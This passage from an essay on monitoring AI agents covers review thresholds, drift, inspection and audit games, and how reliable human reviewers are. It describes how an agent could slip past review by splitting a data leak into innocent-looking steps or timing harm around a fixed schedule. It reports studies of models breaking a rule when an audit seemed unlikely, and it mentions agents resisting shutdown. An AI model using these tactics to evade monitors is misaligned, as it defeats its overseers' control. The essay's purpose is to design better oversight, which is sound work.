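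Medical researchers call this the *spectrum effect*, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Both depend on who is tested, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, although doctors often treat them as fixed. Most diseases range from mild to severe, and most tests have some measurement error, so errors are most common among people close to the cut-off. The test therefore performs worse in groups with more of these people. A pregnancy test will look better in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or not pregnant, than in a wider population that includes very early pregnancies.

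In their worked example, a doctor can draw on two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compares infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other tests the general population and reports 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and a 50% chance by the second's. Both calculations account for the base rate, so correcting for it alone is not enough.

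The example is hypothetical, but the effect occurs in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, there is much evidence that specificity also depends on what other conditions the patients without the disease have. Those patients correspond to the agent's harmless maintenance work.

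For the same reason, a threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied one commercial model at four US health systems that had each tuned it on their own patients. To flag 60% of patients with sepsis, the threshold had to be 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model did worse at the two specialist academic centres, where patients were more complex. A company should expect similar differences between, say, an agent that writes tests and an agent that manages servers.

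Tuning a system on known kinds of harm can make its results look better than they are. In Canale's simulation, detection rules found 85% of attacks of the types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 22% of attacks of types added later. The detection rate of a more sophisticated method, which combined evidence from linked users and devices, fell from 97% to 30%.

### Harm that takes several steps

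So far each harmful act has been a single proposal. To leak a database, though, an agent might have to copy it, compress the copy and upload the file. If the scoring program scores each step separately, the company has three chances to send the leak to review. With a 48% chance at each step and independent scores, the probability that at least one step goes to review is

1 − (1 − 0.48)³ ≈ 0.86.

If the three scores are perfectly correlated, a leak that escapes review at the first step also escapes at the second and third, and the probability of catching it stays at 48%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, it is about 73%. Correlation is likely when one program scores every step, because a program that fails to detect something suspicious in the copying may also fail to detect it in the upload.

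More steps also help the defender less if each one looks more innocent. If splitting the leak into three steps lowers each step's mean score from 2 to 1, each step has a 15% chance of review. Even if the scores are independent, the chance that at least one step is reviewed is then 38%, lower than for a single-step leak.

The sepsis data suggest how strong the correlation can be. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues counted a patient as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis exceeded the threshold. The model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis, but only 19% to 31% of these patients' individual scores exceeded the threshold. At one health system where the figure was 31%, patients had a median of 11 scores. If each score had an independent 31% chance of exceeding the threshold, 11 scores would be enough to flag 98% of patients. The comparison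 is rough because patients with long stays contribute many more scores, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some patients score low throughout.

A company can catch more harmful sequences by combining the scores of individual steps, provided the scores carry separate evidence. Suppose it adds the scores in each three-step sequence and reviews the 2% of sequences with the highest totals. This selects 92% of harmful sequences if all the scores are independent. If the scores move together, adding them doesn't help and the rate is still 48%.

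Canale tested a version of this idea in which suspicion about one account, device or program raised the scores of others linked to it. With at most ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found rose from 62% to 81% for those that crossed several parts of the network, but only from 63% to 66% for the rest. The method relies on knowing which items are linked. Without the inventory of who owned which device, false alarms in the simulation rose by 64%.

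### When the mix changes over time

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases that a scoring program receives. An agent's proposals may drift when its developer updates the model, the company gives it new tasks, or new users phrase requests differently. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes drift in payment monitoring as "continuous, not exceptional", and lists product changes, farming cycles and public holidays among its causes.

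A company can fix its threshold at 2.05 and let the number of reviews vary, or fix the number of reviews at 20 and let the threshold vary. The table compares these two policies under several kinds of drift, assuming that reviewers read a random 20 proposals when more than 20 exceed the fixed threshold.

| What changes | Proposals a day above 2.05 | Selection rate, fixed threshold | Selection rate, fixed budget |
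|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 48% | 48% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 60 | 22% | 48% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 5 | 29% | 48% |
| 5% of harmless proposals become unusual | 60 | 16% | 10% |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 20 | 15% | 15% |

If all scores shift together, perhaps because an updated model writes longer commands, the ranking stays the same and a fixed budget fully corrects for the shift. A fixed threshold either sends reviewers far more actions than they can check or leaves most of their time unused. If the ranking itself gets worse, neither policy restores the selection rate.

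The number of proposals above a fixed threshold rises to 60 both when all scores go up and when some harmless work becomes unusual, so the increase alone doesn't identify the cause. Under a fixed budget, the number of reviews is always 20 and can't reveal a change, so the company should also record how the threshold moves. An increase from 2.05 to 3.28 would be easy to notice. When harmful proposals become subtler, both the count and the threshold stay the same, and the company can detect the problem only by finding harmful proposals that scored low.

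**Drift at fixed thresholds.** *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct, but even correct alerts can be more than staff can handle.

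Slower changes are easier to miss. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of real data and followed it for the next eleven. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, false alarms rose gradually over several years at one hospital, probably because patients' records had come to contain more observations. The AUC and the frequency of the three conditions hardly changed. Alert rates at a second hospital stayed stable.

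**Fixing the budget instead.** *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) resets the threshold for online purchases as a quantile of recent scores, much as the company in the example would. On later transactions, the rule flagged 0.167% of legitimate purchases, against a target of 0.15%, and caught 28% of the fraud. The method sets no target for the share of fraud caught, so that share can vary.

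Review capacity can also change over time. In a simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, a suspicious payment waits for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, then goes through by default. When they halved the team of analysts, 77% of alerts expired unread under a fixed alert threshold, compared with 12% under a threshold that rose as the queue grew. The rising threshold stopped 40% of the stolen money before the first payment, compared with 24% for the fixed one, but total losses were about equal because the fixed threshold stopped more of the money when thieves tried to move it on.

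Even a well-chosen daily budget can fail at busy times. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that surges in alerts, rather than the usual background rate, cause the most serious failures in security teams. Zeimarani and colleagues found that scheduling the same number of analyst hours around when payments arrive cut the share of expired alerts from 52% to 2%. A company whose agents work mostly at night could similarly gain from moving review hours to the night.

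A model's ranking can get worse on later data. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), the fraud model's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.853, and its average precision, which depends much more on the top of the ranking, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions also became rarer, which probably explains part of the drop in average precision.

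A change in the base rate alone does not alter the share of harmful cases that score above a fixed threshold. In the Bitcoin data of *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), the illicit share of transactions fell from 11.1% to 1.8% between one period and the next, and the share of illicit transactions that the model caught fell from 36% to 6%. The paper attributes the drop in detection to a threshold learned when illicit transactions were more common. But by the last period, illicit transactions were back to 11.8% of the total and the model caught only 4% of them, so their characteristics had probably changed as well.

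Retraining the scoring program is the obvious remedy, but it has had mixed results. Monthly retraining kept the detection rate of Canale's malware detector at 96% or higher. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retrained fraud detectors did better than the original but still declined over four successive periods. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.30 to 0.22, while the original model's fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

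## What if the agent anticipates the reviews?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent makes the same harmful proposals whatever rule the company uses. An agent that anticipates the reviews would change its proposals in response. Inspection theory addresses this situation, and its main advice is to choose partly at random which proposals to review, so that the rule still works when the agent knows it.

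### Why a fixed schedule is weak

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a simple inspection game. The agent chooses whether to break a rule and the company chooses whether to review, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell lists the agent's payoff, then the company's.

| | Company reviews | Company does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
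| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No predictable pair of choices by the company and the agent is stable. If the company always reviews, the agent complies, and the reviews are wasted effort. If the company then stops reviewing, the agent gains by violating, which makes reviews worthwhile again.

In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. If the company reviews with probability q, a violation brings the agent 2(1 − q) − q on average. When q is 2/3, this equals zero, which is what the agent gets from complying. The same reasoning for the company gives a violation probability of 1/4, at which the company does equally well on average whether or not it reviews.

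Raising the agent's penalty therefore doesn't reduce violations, a result Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit to Tsebelis. If the penalty rises from 1 to 4, the review probability falls to 1/3, but the agent still violates a quarter of the time. The company responds to the stiffer penalty by reviewing less, which cancels the extra deterrence. It can avoid this only if it keeps reviewing at the old rate when violations seem rare.

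### Spreading a few reviews over many periods

A company with a limited budget also has to decide when to use its reviews. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalises Dresher's model of this problem, which came from early work on arms control. The company has m reviews to spread over n periods. The agent intends to commit up to k violations, at most one per period, and sees each review as it happens. A review always catches a violation in the same period, which ends the game. The agent keeps the rewards of its earlier successes but incurs a penalty of b times the reward it was trying to get.

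Let v(n, m, k) be the value of the game to the company, meaning its average result when both sides play as well as they can. If r is the reward for the next violation, the company's payoffs in the first period are:

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | v(n − 1, m − 1, k) | b × r |
| Company does not review | v(n − 1, m, k) | v(n − 1, m, k − 1) − r |

Three of the four cells lead to a shorter version of the same game, so von Stengel could solve it by working back from the last period. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and number the rewards so that r<sub>k</sub> comes first and r<sub>1</sub> last. The solution uses two sums:

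- s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b<sup>m</sup> + C(n, 1)b<sup>m−1</sup> + … + C(n, m)
- t(n, m, k) = r<sub>k</sub>C(n − 1, m) + r<sub>k−1</sub>C(n − 2, m) + … + r<sub>1</sub>C(n − k, m)

While the company has some reviews left, but fewer than the remaining periods, the value and the probability of a review in the next period are

v(n, m, k) = −t(n, m, k) ÷ s(n, m) and p = s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m).

Take a day with ten periods, two reviews and one intended violation worth 1 to the agent. Then t is C(9, 2) = 36, and the results for three penalties are:

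| Penalty | s(9, 1) | s(10, 2) | Chance of review in first period | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 9 | 45 | 9/45 = 20% | −36/45 = −0.80 |
| Equal to the gain (b = 1) | 10 | 56 | 10/56 ≈ 18% | −36/56 ≈ −0.64 |
| Four times the gain (b = 4) | 13 | 101 | 13/101 ≈ 13% | −36/101 ≈ −0.36 |

With no penalty, the company should choose which two periods to review at random, with all 45 possible pairs equally likely. Each period then has a 20% chance of review, and the violation succeeds 80% of the time. If the company reviewed the same two periods every day, an agent that knew the schedule would succeed every time.

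If the penalty equals the gain, a violation in the first period succeeds with probability 46/56 and fails with probability 10/56. The agent's expected gain is the difference, 36/56, which is also the company's expected loss. The penalty reduces the agent's expected gain from 0.80 to 0.64.

When there is a penalty, the company still makes two reviews but holds more of them back, so the first period is reviewed less often. Each of the first eight periods has an 18% chance of review, the ninth has 21% and the tenth has 36%. Once both reviews are gone, the rest of the day has no protection, and the agent in this model can see that. Holding reviews back lowers the chance of running out before the last period from 80% to 64%.

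A fixed allotment therefore leaves a gap that no finite penalty closes. The company could instead review each period independently with a 20% chance, whatever has happened earlier in the day. With a penalty of four times the gain, a violation is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 in every period, so a slightly larger penalty would deter it. The same penalty leaves the agent with an expected gain of 0.36 when the company has exactly two reviews. Independent draws would make the workload uneven, and the company would need more than two reviews on about a third of days. Von Stengel mentions an agreed overall frequency of inspection as a possible extension of the model.

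The company can follow the rule without knowing what it has missed, because the review probability doesn't depend on how many violations the agent intends or has already got away with. If the agent intends two violations worth 1 each and there is no penalty, it can expect about 1.4 (64/45) successes, but the company should still review the first period with a probability of 20%. Von Stengel proves that the review probability has this property only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. The model also assumes perfect reviewers. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' simpler game, a reviewer who recognised only half of violations could not deter the agent even by reviewing all the time.

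### Announcing the odds

The company can often do better by publishing its review probabilities and binding itself to them than by keeping them secret. It should still keep the individual draws secret. Von Stengel calls this approach *inspector leadership* and imagines a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether to inspect.

If the company expected the agent to comply, it would rather save its review for later, and an agent that foresaw this would violate some of the time. Being bound by the wheel removes that opportunity because the company reviews at the stated rate even when it expects nothing to be wrong.

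Consider again the example with ten periods and two reviews, where the penalty equals the gain. Suppose that a caught violation also harms the company half as much as a successful one, since the company still has to investigate and repair trust. By von Stengel's formulas, the company's expected loss is 0.89 without commitment and 0.64 with it. The review probabilities are the same in both cases. The loss is lower with commitment because the agent then complies as long as any reviews remain, so the company never incurs the loss from a caught violation.

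A company could approximate the wheel by having software pick cases for review at random and making it hard for staff to skip them. Someone has to be able to verify this, because a promise to review at random means little if busy reviewers can drop the dull cases unnoticed.

A publicly known audit policy deters misbehaviour only if the probability of an audit times the penalty is at least as large as the gain. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives this condition in a study of people who adjust their behaviour to satisfy an automated decision rule. At a 2% review rate, the penalty would have to be at least 50 times the gain. If the audits are hidden, deterrence depends on how likely the other side thinks an audit is, which may be lower than the real probability.

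Ticket inspectors face a related choice between uniforms and plain clothes. According to *Visible or Covert?* (2026), uniformed inspectors deter more fare evasion, while plainclothes inspectors may catch more evaders. Visible checks can also make evasion look rarer than it is, because passengers avoid the inspectors. Similarly, a company that reviewed an agent only when the agent could tell could underestimate how often it misbehaves.

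### Several targets

An agent with access to several systems could do harm in more than one place. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this with a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. The hospital can audit only one of several targets. It publishes the probability of auditing each target and sets a level of punishment, and the employee then picks the target with the best expected result for them.

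For example, suppose an agent could gain 10 by leaking a customer database, 6 by leaking source code and 2 by spoiling a test file, and that an audit would reduce any of these gains to zero. If the agent faces no additional punishment, the company should audit the database with probability 62.5% and the source code with probability 37.5%. The agent's expected gain from leaking either one is then 3.75. The test file needs no audits because spoiling it would gain the agent only 2 even if it were never audited.

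If a caught violation also carries a punishment of 5, the best probabilities become about 56%, 39% and 5%, and the agent's expected payoff is about 1.7 for each of the three targets. The punishment makes the two large targets less attractive, so the small one now needs some protection too.

A single cut-off works best for a fixed set of proposals, but an agent that adapts to the audits could exploit anything below it. Against such an agent, the company should spread its audits until no target stands out as the best one to attack. In Blocki and colleagues' solution, every target is either as attractive to the agent as the one it attacks or unattractive enough to need no audits.

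They assume that the attacker knows the policy, because an attacker may learn it by watching and because an audit rule, like a good cipher, should not depend on secrecy. They also assume that punishment has a downside for the auditor, because heavy fines can create a fearful workplace. Without that downside, the auditor could choose the maximum punishment.

Real reviewers also have specialities. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models auditors who can each check only some targets, such as a manager who audits only direct reports. If a company has one specialist who can audit its databases, and that specialist can make one audit per period, the audit probabilities of all the database targets can't add up to more than 1, however many generalists the company hires.

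### Budgets too small to deter

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, ask when a budget is simply too small. In their model, many people claim a benefit, and each has a reason to claim a higher category than the true one. The agency can audit a limited number of claims and penalise false ones. With n claimants, they show that if the number of audits is no more than

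n × (top payment − next payment) ÷ penalty for falsely claiming the top payment,

then everyone claiming the top category is a stable outcome under any audit policy.

With 1,000 claimants, a gap of 1 between the top two payments and a penalty of 10, this threshold is 100 audits. Suppose the agency can do only 20. If 40 people are entitled to the top payment and nobody else claims it, the agency can audit half of the top claims, so a false claim would carry an expected penalty of about 5 for a gain of at most a few units. But if all 1,000 claim the top payment, each claim has a 2% chance of an audit, and the expected penalty for a false one is only 0.2. Honesty and universal lying can therefore both be stable with 20 audits, and Das and colleagues plan for universal lying. Ruling it out without more audits would require a penalty above 50.

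Larger penalties can therefore substitute for audits. Das and colleagues show that doubling a penalty allows the agency to halve the audit probability without changing anyone's incentives. In theory this works for any size of penalty, but reviewers sometimes accuse the innocent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that a firm that loses nothing from false accusations would cut its audits towards zero and raise its penalties without limit. A company that shuts down useful agents by mistake does lose something, because it can no longer use them.

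An agency might hope to do better by looking at the day's claims before deciding whom to audit. Das and colleagues prove that such *adaptive* audits add nothing when three conditions hold:

- The agency pays a price for each audit instead of having a fixed budget.
- From one category to a higher one, the penalty rises by no larger a proportion than the payment does.
- No single claimant can noticeably change the overall mix of claims.

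This is because claimants respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing, and the agency could have set in advance any probabilities that an adaptive policy produces.

A company with one busy agent meets neither the first condition nor the third, because it has a fixed number of reviews and a single agent may produce the whole day's mix of proposals. Das and colleagues' solution for a fixed budget responds to the claims, so the theorem is a poor argument against adjusting reviews during the day. Their advice about budgets applies better here, because it only requires comparing the gain, the penalty and the chance of an audit.

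### Do the premises hold for an AI model?

These models assume that the other side has something to gain, understands the odds and dislikes being caught. Tax evaders and smugglers mostly fit that description, but a language model may not.

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue that deterrence theory could apply better to some machines than to people. Their example is a trading program told to maximise profit, which might learn to manipulate the market. Because it has no moral or emotional motives, it would stop if sanctions lowered its expected profit enough. The argument applies only to systems that choose actions by expected utility and count sanctions as reducing it.

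Nobody writes such a utility function into a language model agent, and these agents can behave quite differently from people in games. In experiments with people, the option to punish free riders raises contributions to a common pool. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), final contributions fell in four of nine models when punishment was available. The models were punishing each other, so the result is little direct evidence about audits, but it is a reason to be careful about applying human results to models.

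The most direct test of deterrence is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which asked 12 models to choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time.

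The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Deterrence theory predicts this pattern for a calculating agent, but it can't explain why these models complied so well when nobody had mentioned a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, seemingly because they treated it as a price.

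Other models barely reacted to the small fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with or without it. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how each model would behave. News that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast, but had no clear effect on GLM 4.7 Flash. A board policy of putting cost first reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine.

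The experiment was limited to one purchase and at most 25 trials per combination, and the fine would have fallen on the company rather than the model. It shows that models can weigh a penalty on behalf of their employer, which is different from fearing one themselves. Still, it qualifies the advice to announce the odds. A company that tells its agent about a 2% audit rate and a mild consequence might get worse behaviour than if it had stated only the rule, so it should test this on the model it uses.

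*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would deter them. Giving them such values could backfire, because an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that disabling agents much more capable than people may become impossible in practice.

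In reply to the first of these worries, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties can affect an agent's behaviour without causing it fear or pain. An agent that reliably acts to bring something about will, in a purely behavioural sense, avoid outcomes that prevent it. If it needs database access to reach its goal, for example, it will try to avoid losing that access. This seems right for an agent that plans over many days, but it is much less convincing for one that starts each task afresh and has nothing at stake beyond the current task.

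Penalties can also work through training, even if the model anticipates nothing. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say a model has an incentive to do something only in the sense that training makes that behaviour more likely. They trained one model to write code or abstain, and a second to look for bugs in the code. In their theory, as in Tsebelis's, stronger penalties for the first model weaken the second model's incentive to check, and no fixed pair of behaviours is stable.

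They therefore adjusted the rewards during training. The share of tasks on which the coding model gave a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%. The share of wrong answers was also lower on a separate set of problems, at 57% against 84%, partly because the model declined to answer much more often. Each method had only one training run. The result supports using audit findings to retrain a model, but a company that can't retrain its agent doesn't get this benefit.

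### Catching an agent that cannot be deterred

Even if deterrence fails on all three counts, reviews would still be useful because the company can act on what it finds. *Governing AI Agents* notes that the law has long allowed a principal to end an agent's authority. Ending a model's access works even if the threat of it doesn't deter the model. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare theories of crime with 18 documented AI incidents from 2026. They argue that controls on opportunity, such as restricting access and protecting targets, carry over to AI more readily than theories that rely on human feelings, because these controls assume nothing about motive. The study covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how well such controls work in general.

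The no-penalty case of von Stengel's game matches this situation exactly, because a caught agent loses only the chance to continue. Suppose the company reviews two of ten periods at random and the agent attempts a violation in all ten. The agent would succeed eight times if the company did nothing after a catch, and 2.7 times on average if the first catch ended its access.

If each harmful proposal has an independent chance c of being caught, an average of (1 − c) ÷ c succeed before the first catch. At the 30% catch rate in the opening example, that is about 2.3. If a reviewer checks a random 2% of proposals and recognises half of the harmful ones among them, c is 1% and the average is 99.

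Repeated audits make a fault more likely to be found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in those checked. If each year's audit is an independent random draw, a given fault has a 32% chance of being found in one year and a 69% chance over three, though three years is a long time to wait if the fault is serious.

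Moving 2 of 20 daily reviews to a random draw, as in the earlier example, gives each of the other 980 proposals a 0.2% chance of review. That would deter only an agent facing a penalty at least 490 times its gain. If reviewers catch half of the harmful proposals they see, nearly 1,000 would get through on average before the first catch, so the draw is still mainly useful for measurement.

Random review is much more effective when the company limits it to the proposals that could do the most damage. If 40 proposals a day would send something outside the company, reviewing 10 at random gives each a 25% chance of being reviewed. The same reviewer would then catch 12.5% of harmful uploads, and an agent would get an average of 7 through before losing its access. That may still be far too many, in which case the company should hold every such proposal for approval and accept the delay.

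Ending access also means losing the agent's useful work. If other copies of the same model are running, the company has to decide whether to suspend them too. The copies may share whatever caused the first violation, so suspending only one could achieve little. But suspending all of them based on one reviewer's judgment would needlessly lose even more work if the reviewer was wrong.

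## How reliable are the reviewers?

A company that suspends an agent because of one reviewer's judgment relies heavily on that reviewer. In the example so far, reviewers recognise half of the harmful proposals they see. In experiments with people, the figure has ranged from about 14% to about 60%.

### A test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's actions one at a time. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts, the requests for approval that appear before an agent acts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed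 text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have cared less about a strange command than a working developer would, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Part of the fall could come from testers who approve everything quickly and so get through more prompts.

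In the running example, the scoring program sends 48% of harmful proposals to review. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of those, the catch rate would be

0.48 × 0.136 ≈ 0.065, or about 6.5%.

This is only an illustration, because the testers answered prompts in the middle of other work, whereas the company's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of 20 selected proposals. But it does show that raising accuracy would help more than adding reviews. At 13.6% accuracy, doubling the budget to 40 reviews a day would raise the catch rate only to about 8%, while keeping the 20 reviews and raising accuracy to 50% would bring it to 24%.

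### Why other studies find higher rates

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action themselves refused 59.6% of these overreaching actions and approved 94% of the actions that the task required.

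These participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the whole day required only 18 decisions, each taking about eight seconds. Even so, the refusal rate depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller might welcome the call.

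Another 35 participants in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked to decide on overreaching actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. The study can't establish why the rates differ, but it suggests that showing people fewer prompts does not by itself make them more careful with the ones they still see.

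Reviewing code takes longer and requires more skill. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the available checks but broke a requirement. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

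In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say which of their approvals need a second look. The time they took was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

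Programming skill also seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

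A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not.

The table applies each study's accuracy to the running example. The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking, but the results give a rough idea of the range.

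| What the reviewer had to notice | Accuracy | Catch rate if 48% go to review |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous command among routine prompts (Anthropic, people) | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| A silent defect in code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | 19% |
| An action beyond the user's request (Yan) | 60% | 29% |
| A dangerous command among routine prompts (Anthropic, classifier) | 89% | 43% |

Even a careful reviewer sometimes can't tell what a proposed action will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. Approving the command "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever the script contains. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user has seen which files changed, so the reviewer judges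 the effects instead of the command. Holding changes aside doesn't protect a password that the agent has already read, so their system also requires approval before the agent can open sensitive files.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without scrutiny after seeing many similar ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability of approving actions one by one.

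Anthropic reports that in real use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The low rejection rate for prompts is partly expected, since most are for safe commands. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger. The same users do often push back when asked about the work as a whole, but this doesn't show that they would find a harmful step hidden in a plan.

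Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point avoided prompts by either bypassing permissions or telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of the 290 failure reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Those reports include only failures that somebody made public, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

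Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change over months instead of minutes. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later part of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

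Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** The agents' code was good, and reviewers learned that it needed less checking.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had a growing backlog and cleared it by approving more.
- **Habituation.** After many uneventful reviews, people stopped looking closely.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates, because the reviewers whose rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, so the pattern fits justified trust as well. All four main agents received updates during the study, which may have improved their code, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

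Some of their other results suggest that approval didn't rise simply because the agents improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean a longer queue or slower reading. Workload and habituation may both have contributed. A company would want to know how much each mattered, because extra staff would help with workload but not necessarily with habituation.

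### When harm is rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In laboratory tasks where people search images for a target, making the target rare can raise the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates two possible causes. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before calling something harmful. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not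 change reliably.

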